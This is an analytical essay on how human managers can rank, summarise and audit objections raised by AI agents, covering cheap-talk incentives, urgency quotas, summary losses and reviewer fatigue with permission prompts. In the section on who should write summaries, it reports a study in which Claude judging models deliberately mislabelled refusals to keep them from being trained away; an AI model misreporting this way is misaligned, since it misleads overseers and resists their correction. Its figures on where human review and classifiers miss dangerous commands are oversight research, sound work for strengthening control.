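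Suppose the reviewer has an hour. If she ranks by severity alone, she spends all of it on the supplier. The company's directors discussed that risk last month and accepted it, so her reading is unlikely to change anything, and the expected saving is only $10,000. Ranking by expected saving per minute instead, she reads the other four in 29 minutes and saves an expected $57,800. Ranking by severity fails because it doesn't account for whether an answer could still change or how long it takes to find out. Ranking by the chance of success alone would also be a mistake, since it puts the dead link first.

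The rule also gives the value of a minute of the reviewer's time, which is needed to set the escalation threshold. If the reviewer had only nine minutes, she would read about payroll, the legal hold and the dead link. A new one-minute objection would have to be worth more than $1,800 to replace the dead link.

The estimates are the weak point, particularly when a tiny probability is multiplied by a huge loss. If the supplier objection had a 4% chance of changing the decision instead of 0.2%, it would rise from last place to third. Despite its rank, a reviewer with only an hour should then read only that objection, because it would save an expected $200,000. Saving per minute is a good guide only when each objection takes a small part of the available time. A sensible company might therefore spend two minutes checking whether the directors considered the risk before it drops an objection with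 millions of dollars at stake.

A more careful version of the score would subtract the expected harm done when mistaken objections succeed. In the legal-hold case, the earlier figures give a 14% chance that the manager wrongly keeps data, a mistake that costs $10,000. That takes $1,400 off the expected saving and lowers the score to about $3,770 a minute. The correction matters more for agents that argue well but are often wrong.

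### Who assigns the rank

The objecting agent has the best access to the facts, such as what the files contain and whether the deletion runs in ten minutes or next month. But it lacks information about what else is in the queue, and its confidence may be unreliable. Of the 17 users who assessed overconfidence for Mittal and colleagues, 13 had experienced an agent that sounded more certain than it should have.

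A separate model could read every objection, score them all on the same scale, and learn from past answers which kinds tend to succeed. However, it usually sees only what the objecting model wrote, so it may score a badly written objection about a real lawsuit below a fluent one with no substance. Giving it the underlying files would help with this problem. If the two models are copies of each other, though, they may have the same blind spots, and the files would not help with those.

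Fixed rules are cruder but harder to get around by persuasion. A company might decide that a person always reads objections to irreversible deletions or to payments above $50,000. Users in the Mittal study tended to favor rules of this kind, often proposing changes to an agent's permissions after it overstepped its authority. It is also easy to check afterwards whether a rule was followed. But rules miss dangers nobody foresaw, and a low threshold can fill the reviewer's day with routine cases.

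The three methods work best on different parts of the formula. The agent can report facts that someone can verify, such as whether an action is reversible and when it will run. A separate model can turn those facts into a score, and fixed rules can set a minimum score for the few categories where a missed objection would be ruinous. The agent's own opinion of its message's urgency should probably count least.

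### Why "urgent" loses its meaning

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender gives up nothing to send it and the receiver can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender who knows something that a receiver needs for a decision, when the two want somewhat different outcomes. It proves that, in equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

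Suppose an objection's urgency is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The reviewer wants to give each objection attention equal to its urgency, but each agent wants 0.1 more for its own. A ten-point scale wouldn't last, because agents would report a point too high and the reviewer would learn to discount their reports. The most informative scale that would last has two labels, "ordinary" for objections below 0.3 and "urgent" for the rest. The reviewer gives each ordinary objection 0.15, the group's average urgency, and each urgent one 0.65. An agent whose objection is at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either label. Agents therefore mark 70% of objections as urgent, even though each wants only a little extra attention. If they wanted 0.25 extra, the labels would convey no information.

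An AI agent may behave this way without being selfish. If it works on one task and doesn't see the two hundred others, it may overrate its own claim on the reviewer's time. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on cheap talk, full honesty is possible when sender and receiver want the same thing, while talk between exact opponents conveys nothing useful. If training made agents care about the whole queue as much as their own tasks, free labels could work again, though they would still reflect each agent's errors about its own accuracy.

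### Rationing the urgent label

A company can also limit how many objections an agent may mark as urgent. If an agent has 100 objections and can mark only ten, marking a trivial one leaves one fewer mark for a serious one. The agent then has a reason to mark the ten most urgent, even if it would otherwise mark all 100.

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, gave the general theory. In one of their examples, two people vote on a series of choices and care either a little or a lot about each. On a single choice, everyone would claim to care a lot. If each person must make that claim on exactly one of two choices, they will honestly pick the one that matters more to them. The general mechanism requires each participant's reports to match the frequencies the designer expects. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that being as truthful as those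 frequencies allow is then an equilibrium, and that the share of false reports shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows.

With 100 objections, some false labels are unavoidable. If each objection has an independent 10% chance of being urgent, the number of urgent ones will often be as low as seven or as high as thirteen, so an agent that must mark exactly ten as urgent will mislabel two or three on average. The share of false labels is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of objections, so four times as many objections would roughly halve that share.

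Finer scales are less reliable. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected part of the original result after finding that one forced lie can set off others. An agent that has run out of "high" marks may call a high case "medium", which uses up a "medium" mark and forces another false label. This can't happen with two labels, but a scale with five could produce up to four times as many false labels as the quota itself requires. That is a reason to ration a single "urgent" mark rather than a five-point scale.

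The theorem rests on strong assumptions. Each participant faces many similar decisions, and the designer knows how often each level of urgency occurs. Urgency is independent across decisions and participants. Payoffs add up across decisions, and the designer's plan for responding to the reports is efficient, meaning no other plan would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Participants know their own payoffs without needing anyone else's information. Jackson and Sonnenschein note that without this last condition, an approximately truthful equilibrium still exists, but others may be far from truthful.

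Small errors in the expected frequencies do limited harm. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, consider a doctor who chooses among three drugs under a quota that underestimates the need for one of them by one percentage point. With many patients, fewer than 2% would get the wrong drug. Large errors do more harm, and they can come when the labels matter most. For example, if a new lawsuit makes 30 of an agent's 100 objections urgent, a quota of ten leaves at least 20 of them unmarked.

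Copies of one model fit the independence assumption poorly, because they tend to object to the same things at once and would all run short of marks at the same time. Jackson and Sonnenschein's mechanism for larger groups also tests for collusion. If participants' reports are more closely related than independence would predict, it replaces them with random ones. Agents that had all honestly noticed the same lawsuit could fail this test. Santos and Fernández Anta have extended the mechanism to participants with correlated preferences, though their work concerns dividing resources and tasks.

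Many agents also don't run long enough to choose between objections. An instance that runs for an hour and objects once has no other objections to compare that one with, so a 10% quota either gives it no marks or lets it mark the objection without giving up another. The company could instead give all copies a shared allowance, but the first copies to object would use it up unless something compared their objections. A separate ranking model could do that, but then the quota would add little.

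### How conferences cap submissions

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, faces a similar surge in AI-assisted work that people must read. Its 2027 rules limit each author to five papers. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the 2025 and 2026 conferences each drew about 800 submissions, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 in 2027, or perhaps many more without limits. STOC later published a list of 1,665 submissions.

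The number might have been higher without the cap, but limiting each author's submissions clearly doesn't limit the total, because more people can submit. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, set its limit at 20 papers per author, which fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded the year before. It also allows each author at most one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. The organisers recognise that this gives qualified reviewers a reason to add their names to papers they didn't work on. A company with AI agents would have a worse version of the same problem. If each instance gets ten urgent marks, starting another instance creates ten more, so the limit has to apply to whoever starts the instances.

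STOC also requires authors to submit a 20-to-30-minute video explaining their paper. The video is meant to check that they understand it, but it also discourages careless submissions because making it takes up a researcher's scarce time. An AI, however, could produce a long supporting document for every trivial objection with almost no effort, and the reviewer would then have more to read. For agents, a limit on the number of marks is probably more useful than a demand for effort.

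### Paying for tips that turn out to be right

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, sorts tips from the public about possible fraud. It tries to attract good tips by paying for results. According to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), people whose original information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million can receive awards totaling 10% to 30% of the money.

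*SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026), by the law firm Phillips and Cohen, reports that the SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, up from about 24,980 the year before, and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in 31 cases. Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026) reports more than twice as many awards in fiscal 2026. But WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports 348 SEC enforcement actions in total that year, including those that didn't start with a tip. If the number of tips stayed at its 2025 level, there was at most about one action for every 78 tips.

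These figures can't show how well the SEC sorts its tips, because cases take years, some tips add to investigations already under way, and the SEC may read a tip carefully and rightly drop it. But they show that paying only for successful tips doesn't keep the number of tips down, since a weak tip takes little effort to send and could still win a large award.

Money means nothing to an AI agent, but its operator can record how often its urgent marks prove justified. This is easier to do for AI agents than for human tipsters, most of whom report only once or twice. If 60% of one model's urgent marks are justified and 5% of another's are, the first should get more of the allowance. The score should depend on later evidence, such as whether the lawsuit was real, and not on whether the manager agreed. Otherwise a company that trains its agents on the score will reward persuasion, which raises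 *q′* as well as *q*.

### Checking the objections nobody read

A company can check whether it is discarding the right objections only by reading some of the ones it discards. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 discarded objections chosen at random and finds none that should have changed a decision. If 1% of all the discarded objections should have changed one, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. She can therefore say with roughly 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

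If a sample of *n* objections contains no serious misses, the upper limit on the rate of serious misses is about 3/*n*. Finding one in a sample of 300 raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%. If the reviewer would spot only 80% of serious misses, finding none in 300 puts the limit at about 1.25%.

That may not be very reassuring, because 120 objections go unread each day in the earlier example, and a rate just below 1% could still mean missing about six serious objections in a five-day week. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, she would have to read about 3,000 discarded objections, which would take 300 hours at six minutes each. Even the sample of 300 takes 30 hours. At half an hour a day, she would need 60 working days to finish it, and by then the company may have changed the model or the ranking rules, making the early results out of date.

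She can learn more in the same time by sampling more heavily from objections with high stakes or scores just below the cut-off, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Every discarded objection still needs some chance of selection, because the ranking may be most wrong about those it scored lowest. She should also group repeated objections first and sample from the groups. If 250 of the 300 objections repeat one point because they came from copies that had read the same memo, she has checked only about 51 separate points. Finding no wrongly discarded objections would then limit the error rate among distinct points only to about 6%.

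## What is lost when intermediaries summarise objections

Even when objections are well ranked, each takes about six minutes to read and check, so a reviewer at a load ratio of 4 never learns what most of the queue contains. She can learn something about the whole queue from a summary written by an *intermediary*, a person or AI system that condenses objections before the principal sees them.

The intermediary usually groups objections by subject and merges those that make the same point. It then shortens the list to fit the reader's time and passes it on. If the result is still too long, someone condenses several of these lists into a shorter one in the same way.

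### From ten objections to three lines

Suppose ten agents object to the order to delete customer records more than seven years old:

| | Archive | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sales | Ten-year sales trends need these figures |
| 2 | Marketing | Campaign comparisons use the long-run sales figures |
| 3 | Finance | Forecasts use the long-run sales figures |
| 4 | Support | Customers with ten-year warranties may need proof of purchase |
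| 5 | Repairs | Warranty repairs need the purchase date |
| 6 | Returns | Warranty refunds need the purchase price |
| 7 | Payroll | The deletion would slow the month-end payroll run |
| 8 | Billing | The deletion would slow month-end invoicing |
| 9 | Contracts | Forty files mention a lawsuit and may be under legal hold |
| 10 | Website | Some help pages link to records that will disappear |

The intermediary sorts them into records that someone may still need (1 to 6, and 9), timing (7 and 8) and side effects (10). Merging duplicates leaves five distinct reasons. It has room for three lines, so it writes one for each group:

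- Seven agents report that people still need some of the old records, for example for sales trends and warranty claims.
- Two agents ask to run the deletion after month-end.
- One agent warns of broken links on the help pages.

Every line of the summary is true, including the count of seven. As examples for the first line, the intermediary chose two reasons that were each given by three agents, which left out the lawsuit. The broken links got their own line only because they fitted no other group. The manager sensibly replies that sales and support should export what they need and that the deletion can run next week. The forty files are then deleted, and she never learns about the lawsuit.

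At 250 words a minute, she reads the three lines in about ten seconds. A sentence on each of the five distinct reasons would have taken her about 30 seconds, so the last round of shortening saved her about 20.

### Losses across layers

At the same rate, 160 objections would produce 16 digests totalling 48 lines. A department head might want those condensed again, and a director might want a still shorter version. If each of these three layers keeps 90% of the decisive points it receives, about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) will reach the director.

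If three layers of summary each keep 90% of points and drop the rest at random, about 73% of points survive. But if all three layers summarise in the same way, they will tend to drop the same unusual points. Suppose a tenth of all points are unusual, and each layer keeps 98% of ordinary points but only 18% of unusual ones. Each layer alone would still keep 90% of a typical set of points. After three layers, about 85% of all points survive, more than in the random case, but only about one in 170 of the unusual points does.

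With these numbers, the shared habit therefore does more harm than random losses if more than about 23% of decisive points are unusual. If half are unusual, only 47% of decisive points survive. Half may be a realistic share, because an objection is most useful when it contains something the principal hasn't already considered.

A later intermediary can't restore what an earlier one dropped without going back to the originals. *ConCise* (2026), which presents a method for AI systems that gather evidence over several rounds, derives this from the information theory theorem that processing a message cannot add information about its source. It compares rewriting a running summary after each round with appending a short conclusion and leaving it unchanged. Appending prevents losses from building up, but the text grows with every round.

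For objections, the growth may be manageable. If the 160 objections contain 30 distinct points, as in the earlier example, a 25-word sentence on each takes three minutes to read, and the company needs no second layer. Even at 5,000 objections a day, the list would take about 94 minutes to read if the number of distinct points grew in proportion.

Layers of summary used to be harder to avoid because models could take in only a few pages at once. In 2021, OpenAI had a model summarise whole books by condensing passages and then condensing the summaries. Current models can read a long queue of objections in one pass, so a company should ask whether it needs layers before adding them. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) gives another reason for caution, because it found that information became distorted when models repeatedly processed model output, mainly in chains of translations.

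### What language models leave out

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They looked for conclusions broader than those in the original. A summary might drop a quantity, restate a past-tense result as a present-tense fact, or turn a finding into a recommendation.

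The odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, while the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. For full medical articles, the odds were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies raised the odds by about 90% compared with a plain request. Using a setting that makes output less random cut the odds by 76%.

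These models date from 2025 or earlier, and a change of tense is often harmless. But the qualifications in an objection can decide the answer. An intermediary could turn "Forty files may be under legal hold" into "old customer files are under legal hold", and the manager might stop the whole deletion. Broadening claims like this makes weak objections sound stronger, so it raises *q′*, the chance that a mistaken objection succeeds.

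Models also omit key information. In *Gavel* (2026), a test on long legal cases, they did this more often than they invented information. For the longest cases, every model wrote much shorter summaries than people did. Readers can check an invented claim against the original, but they can't tell from the summary alone that something is missing.

AI summaries capture unusual opinions slightly less well than common ones. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on opinions from the American public. For two of the questions, one on tariffs and one on how AI changes life, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and asked people whether they thought most Americans would disagree with them. A scoring model trained on human ratings then judged how well each summary captured each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Self-described minority opinions scored up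 to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. When the researchers used software to identify opinions with unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups differed by 0.001 to 0.002.

The gaps are real but much smaller than the 98% and 18% in the example above. However, they are averages, and a small average gap could come from a few opinions that the summaries left out completely. People who described themselves as in the minority also tended to hedge, with phrases such as "I'm not sure", and the researchers suggest that this made their views easier to overlook. An agent that honestly writes "may be under legal hold" could have its objection overlooked for the same reason. Models also tend to be less specific when they write public comments instead of summarising them. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) found that models' feedback on proposed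 US rules lacked the specific grounding and personal experience in people's comments.

*Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (Gong, Sur and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure such losses. A model turns the source into questions, and the loss is the number of questions a reader can't answer from the summary. Plotting the loss against the summary's length shows how much each extra word reduces it. The three-line digest answers four of five questions about the deletion (who needs sales figures, who needs warranty records, when to run the job and which links break). It scores 80%, although the question it leaves unanswered is worth $100,000.

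Gong and colleagues sort questions by level of detail but give equal weight to all questions within a level. On that measure, the most efficient summary keeps whichever facts take the fewest words to state. A company could weight each question by the loss its answer would prevent, but it would need the same uncertain estimates that make triage difficult.

Summaries can also hide disagreement. Canada's government used several language models to condense 32 papers and reports from an expert group on AI strategy. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) compared the government's published account with the originals and with summaries he obtained from ChatGPT and Perplexity. The experts agreed that people must be able to trust AI, but some wanted to regulate quickly while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt domestic companies. The government's account presented trust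 as a settled objective.

The models may not have been at fault. Geist had asked AI for areas of disagreement, and officials may have softened the government's text. Scassa notes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that people slant summaries without AI too. The government also summarised 64,600 responses from the public without saying how many expressed each view. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* counted keywords in the responses and found that 35.6% of entries mentioned economic benefits and 34.6% mentioned harms from AI. Asking explicitly for disagreements and counts takes the reader almost no extra effort.

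### Consult and the 5% threshold

The UK government has tested this kind of summarising on a large scale with Consult, a tool its Incubator for AI built to sort responses to public consultations. Consult generates a list of themes for each question, officials edit and approve the list, and a language model then assigns each response to one or more themes.

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a disability benefits consultation in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. It measures agreement on themes with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly added themes. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses. The Incubator's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports a score of 0.76 in an earlier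 Scottish test, where reviewers left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses.

Reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own, and the median check took 19 seconds, so the scores may partly measure how readily people accept a suggestion. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that a similar tool had an F1 score of 0.75 against people who had worked without seeing its output and 0.93 against people who had edited its output. The two tests used different questions, which could explain some of the difference.

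Consult seems good at finding the main themes, which is what officials mostly want from it, but a decisive objection may not belong to a main theme. When the evaluators checked whether reviewers' corrections changed the ranking of themes, they left out any theme with less than 5% of the responses. In a queue of 160 objections, the same cutoff would exclude any point made by fewer than eight agents.

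Reviewers also marked 4.5% of responses "none of the above", meaning they made a substantive point that no theme covered. The evaluators reasonably took this as a sign that the list had no large gaps, but it still amounts to about 3,200 responses. Objections that fit no theme should go to a person instead of being left out of the digest. At the same rate, a queue of 160 objections would contain about seven of these, which take under nine minutes to read at 300 words each.

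The Department for Transport's tool looks for rare points separately and calls them "golden insights". It also has several models read the responses in different orders and then merges their lists. In the blind test, it found 124 of the 165 main themes people had found. The department stresses that missing a theme at this stage causes further errors, because the tool can't later assign responses to it.

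The evidence on rare points is weaker. In live use, the tool had already found 90% of the 749 golden insights on the reviewers' final lists. But reviewers read only a random sample of responses. Reviewing 100 responses took between one and five hours, and the live questions averaged about 6,200 responses each. Someone who reads 100 of them has about a 5% chance of seeing a point that three people made, so the reviewers had little chance of noticing most of the rare points that the tool missed.

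### Who should write the summary

A company could give the job to a human deputy, to a model from another developer, or to another instance of the model that objected:

| Intermediary | Time to read 160 objections | Blind spots shared with the objecting agents | Likely interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human deputy | 3.2 hours, without checking facts | Few | Protecting past decisions or avoiding trouble with the manager |
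| Model from another developer | Minutes | Some | May have values of its own at stake |
| Another instance of the objecting model | Minutes | Most | Likely to agree with the objection |

A deputy who knows the business is the most likely to see why a reference to a lawsuit matters. The experts' summaries in Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison did not significantly broaden the conclusions. But a deputy soon has limited time for each objection too, and if he wrote the deletion order, he has a reason to make the objections sound minor.

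Another instance of the same model may follow the objecting agent's argument best, but it is also likely to miss whatever the agent missed. Using a model from another developer reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) used models to judge summaries and didn't let any model judge its own summaries, but it warns that the models may still share biases from similar training.

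An intermediary may also fully understand an objection and still misreport it. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave models records of simulated tasks in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The judging models only had to label whether Claude had followed the instruction, and it plainly had not. The researchers told them that the label "non-compliant" would be used to train such refusals out of future models.

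Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of cases. Some wrote in their reasoning that the true label would discourage behaviour they considered right. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, one model's error rate fell from 74% to 3%. A stricter definition of compliance cut errors to between 7% and 23%, partly because several models declined to answer. Models from other developers made far fewer errors. But the researchers had chosen cases that Claude models tend to care about, so other models might behave the same way on issues that matter to them.

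These were simulations designed to find failures, and a label is simpler than a summary. But a slanted summary is harder to detect than a wrong label, because a label has a right answer that someone can check, while many summaries of an objection are defensible. An intermediary that agrees with an objection could sharpen its wording and leave out the evidence against it.

Hiding the consequences from the intermediary might help. Removing the sentence about training cut another Claude model's error rate from 86% to 28%. But a summariser of objections can't be completely unaware of the consequences, because it has to know what is at stake to judge which points are decisive.

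### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss who lacks information will often approve what a better-informed subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly could be much worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the boss keeps the right to decide.

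In their model, the boss learns enough to choose for herself with probability *E*, and her best option is then worth *B*. Otherwise she relies on the subordinate, who is informed with probability *e* and whose choice gives her a fraction *α* of *B* on average. Leaving out the cost of gathering information, her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

Suppose the manager reads 40 of the 160 objections in full and decides the rest from the digest, so *E* is 25%. If the intermediary is always informed and *α* is 90%, she gets 92.5% of the best possible value. Nearly three-quarters of that comes from answers the intermediary in effect chose.

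It probably also influences the other 40, since the digest helps her decide which originals to open. In the archive case, the manager signs the order to go ahead, but an earlier step had already decided the outcome by putting the lawsuit under "records people still need".

Aghion and Tirole also give a reason to leave subordinates alone. Subordinates have more incentive to gather information when their boss is too busy to overrule them, since their proposals are more likely to go through. This could apply to a human deputy, but an AI intermediary probably doesn't need such encouragement to read the files, so there is less to lose by checking its work.

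### Checking a summary

Assume that the manager receives the list with one sentence for each of 30 points, which takes three minutes to read, and that the lawsuit is missing from it. There are several ways she might recover it:

| Check | Her extra reading time | Chance of recovering the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the originals | 72 seconds for each one she opens | Depends on whether she opens the right one |
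| Spot check of 20 originals | 24 minutes | 12.5% |
| Objectors confirm their points | Under a minute for eight disputes | High if the agent notices the omission |
| A second, independent summary | Three minutes | 18% to 90% |

Links work best for checking a point that the digest mentions. In *MAPLE* (2026), a test on medical summaries, models scored 86% to 91% at identifying the sentences behind a statement, but 66% to 85% at marking the exact phrases. They tended to mark too little, so a link should open the whole objection. A link also has to start from a line in the digest. In the three-line version, the lawsuit was one of seven objections behind the first line, but that line gives a manager no reason to open them. If she opened them anyway, in random order, she would need about five minutes on average to reach the lawsuit.

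Spot checks are good at exposing a careless intermediary. If it leaves out the main point of 10% of objections, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of catching at least one omission. But any particular objection that lost its main point has only a one-in-eight chance of being in the sample. As with audits of discarded objections, the result mainly shows how far to trust the process.

If the objecting agents check the summary, the manager doesn't have to read every original objection. Each agent receives the line meant to cover its objection and answers whether its decisive point is there. If the point is missing, the agent may add one sentence of at most 25 words. The contracts agent would see "people still need some of the old records" and add that forty files may be evidence in a lawsuit. If an agent has already shut down, the company can give its original message to a new instance to do the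 check.

Agents may be poor judges of a summary. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, people wrote their opinions and rated how well a summary of other people's views captured their own. When general-purpose models rated the same summaries, the correlation with the human ratings never reached 0.4. An agent that only checks whether its own point was included has an easier task, but a company should still test it on digests with known omissions. Some agents may dispute fair summaries to get more attention, but the one-sentence limit keeps these disputes quick to read.

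A second summary helps only as far as its errors differ from the first's. If both drop 10% of points at random, only 1% will be missing from both. If both keep just 18% of unusual points, as in the earlier example, 67% of those points will be missing from both, even when the errors are otherwise independent. The second summariser should therefore be a different model, preferably with a different instruction, such as to list every reason that only one agent gave.

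The manager would need about seven minutes to read the digest, eight disputes and a second summary. In the rest of her four hours she could review 38 objections in full, compared with 40 if she had no digest. A spot check of 20 originals would take as long as another four reviews, so she might do one a week and run the other checks every day.

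## What repeated review does to the reader

A manager who spends four hours a day on objections will be tired by the last of them and will have given much the same answer dozens of times. She may start *rubber-stamping*, or giving her habitual answer without examining the case. If her habit is to accept objections, the agents in effect make the decisions, and if it is to dismiss them, the agents might as well not object. On the earlier figures for the archive, accepting everything loses less than dismissing everything, but it gives up the chance to catch an agent whose judgement or values have gone wrong.

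Button labels affect which habit a reviewer forms. Clicking "Proceed" grants an agent's request to run a command but overrules an agent's objection to a deletion, so a reviewer who has learned to click whatever keeps the work moving will accept permission requests and dismiss objections. A company could reverse the second habit by preselecting a button labelled "Follow the agent's advice", so that pressing Enter accepts the objection, but she would read no more than before. Her usual answer matters too, because after rightly confirming thirty orders in a row she will expect to confirm the next one. Buttons that name the outcome, such as "Delete the forty files" and "Keep the forty files", would probably help a little, since she would have to notice what she is choosing.

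### How often people notice a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large experiment on habitual acceptance of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded each tester's answer. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

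Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command they were shown. Auto mode, an AI classifier that checks commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of those commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other two numbers follow by subtraction:

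| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed everything the classifier let through, the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. Testers caught about 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% overall, so they did not make up for its misses.

Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the 13.6% is unlikely to be off by more than about two points through chance. The evidence on fatigue is weaker. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, and testers who clicked quickly may have gone through more prompts before reaching it, so the drop from 17% to 5% could partly reflect differences between testers. The testers also had no data of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although people who know they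 are being evaluated often take more care. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands. It also makes the classifier, and it published the results while announcing that auto mode would become the default.

Two smaller experiments found much higher refusal rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who decided on every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. They were selective, with four in five stopping the assistant from announcing publicly that the user was travelling but only one in eight stopping it from phoning the airport to confirm a flight.

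*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that look harmless without their history. In its example, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but it built the file from invoice details that the user had said to leave out. Eighty volunteers judged 12 requests each, half of them harmful. One group saw a conventional prompt with a short description. Another saw the user's original instruction, the file's history and a sentence combining them, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

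| Study and prompt | Share of requests that were harmful | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, command text | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, plain description | 39% | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined consequence | 50% | 75.8% |

The studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most. But people refused far more of the harmful requests when sessions were short, descriptions were in plain language and harmful requests were common. The 13.6% is therefore not a fixed limit on what human reviewers can do.

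### How much an approval is worth

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody is reading. If 1% were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. A better test is how much more likely a command is to be safe once someone has approved it.

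Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. If people refuse 13.6% of the dangerous ones and 3% of the safe ones, they approve about 86 dangerous requests and 9,603 safe ones. The share of dangerous requests has then fallen only from 1% to about 0.89%. The same calculation works for other reviewers:

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused | Safe requests refused | Danger among approved requests | Danger among refused requests |
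|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, on average | 13.6% | 3% | 0.89% | 4.4% |
| Person after 50 prompts | 5% | 3% | 0.98% | 1.7% |
| Auto mode | 89% | 0.4% | 0.11% | 69% |

The 0.4% comes from an earlier version of auto mode, which Anthropic ran on 10,000 commands from its employees. The table is only an illustration because it combines rates from testers, ordinary users and staff. But if a tired person refuses 5% of dangerous requests and 3% of safe ones, her approval or refusal is almost no evidence of whether a request is dangerous.

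This is a problem for any system that learns from people's answers, including a model that ranks objections by which kinds have succeeded before. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer agents' requests. How closely participants looked at a request depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. The researchers therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. A refusal can also be ambiguous, because the person may be rejecting one command or the whole approach. If a manager dismisses twenty objections about legal holds on a busy Friday, a ranking model could learn to put the next one at the bottom of the queue.

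### When people push back

Claude Code users who approve nearly every command reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans are written in ordinary language, and rejecting one is an easy way to ask for changes. The high rejection rate is encouraging for objections, which are also written in ordinary language and also concern what the agent should do. But plans probably come up much less often than permission prompts. If a manager had to judge forty plans a day, she might approve nearly all of them, as she does with commands.

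Many users avoid the prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which give an agent broad control of a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even an attentive user could not have made an informed choice. A manager with a "don't ask again" button for objections could similarly get her load ratio below 1 while the objections went unaddressed.

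### Alerts that give a reason

The testers in Anthropic's experiment had to spot a danger that nothing on the screen pointed out. In an objection, the agent states what may be wrong and why, so the manager only has to judge whether the agent is right. That should make the danger easier to notice, but checking a court docket takes much longer than reading a command. Because of these differences, the 13.6% is not an estimate of *q*.

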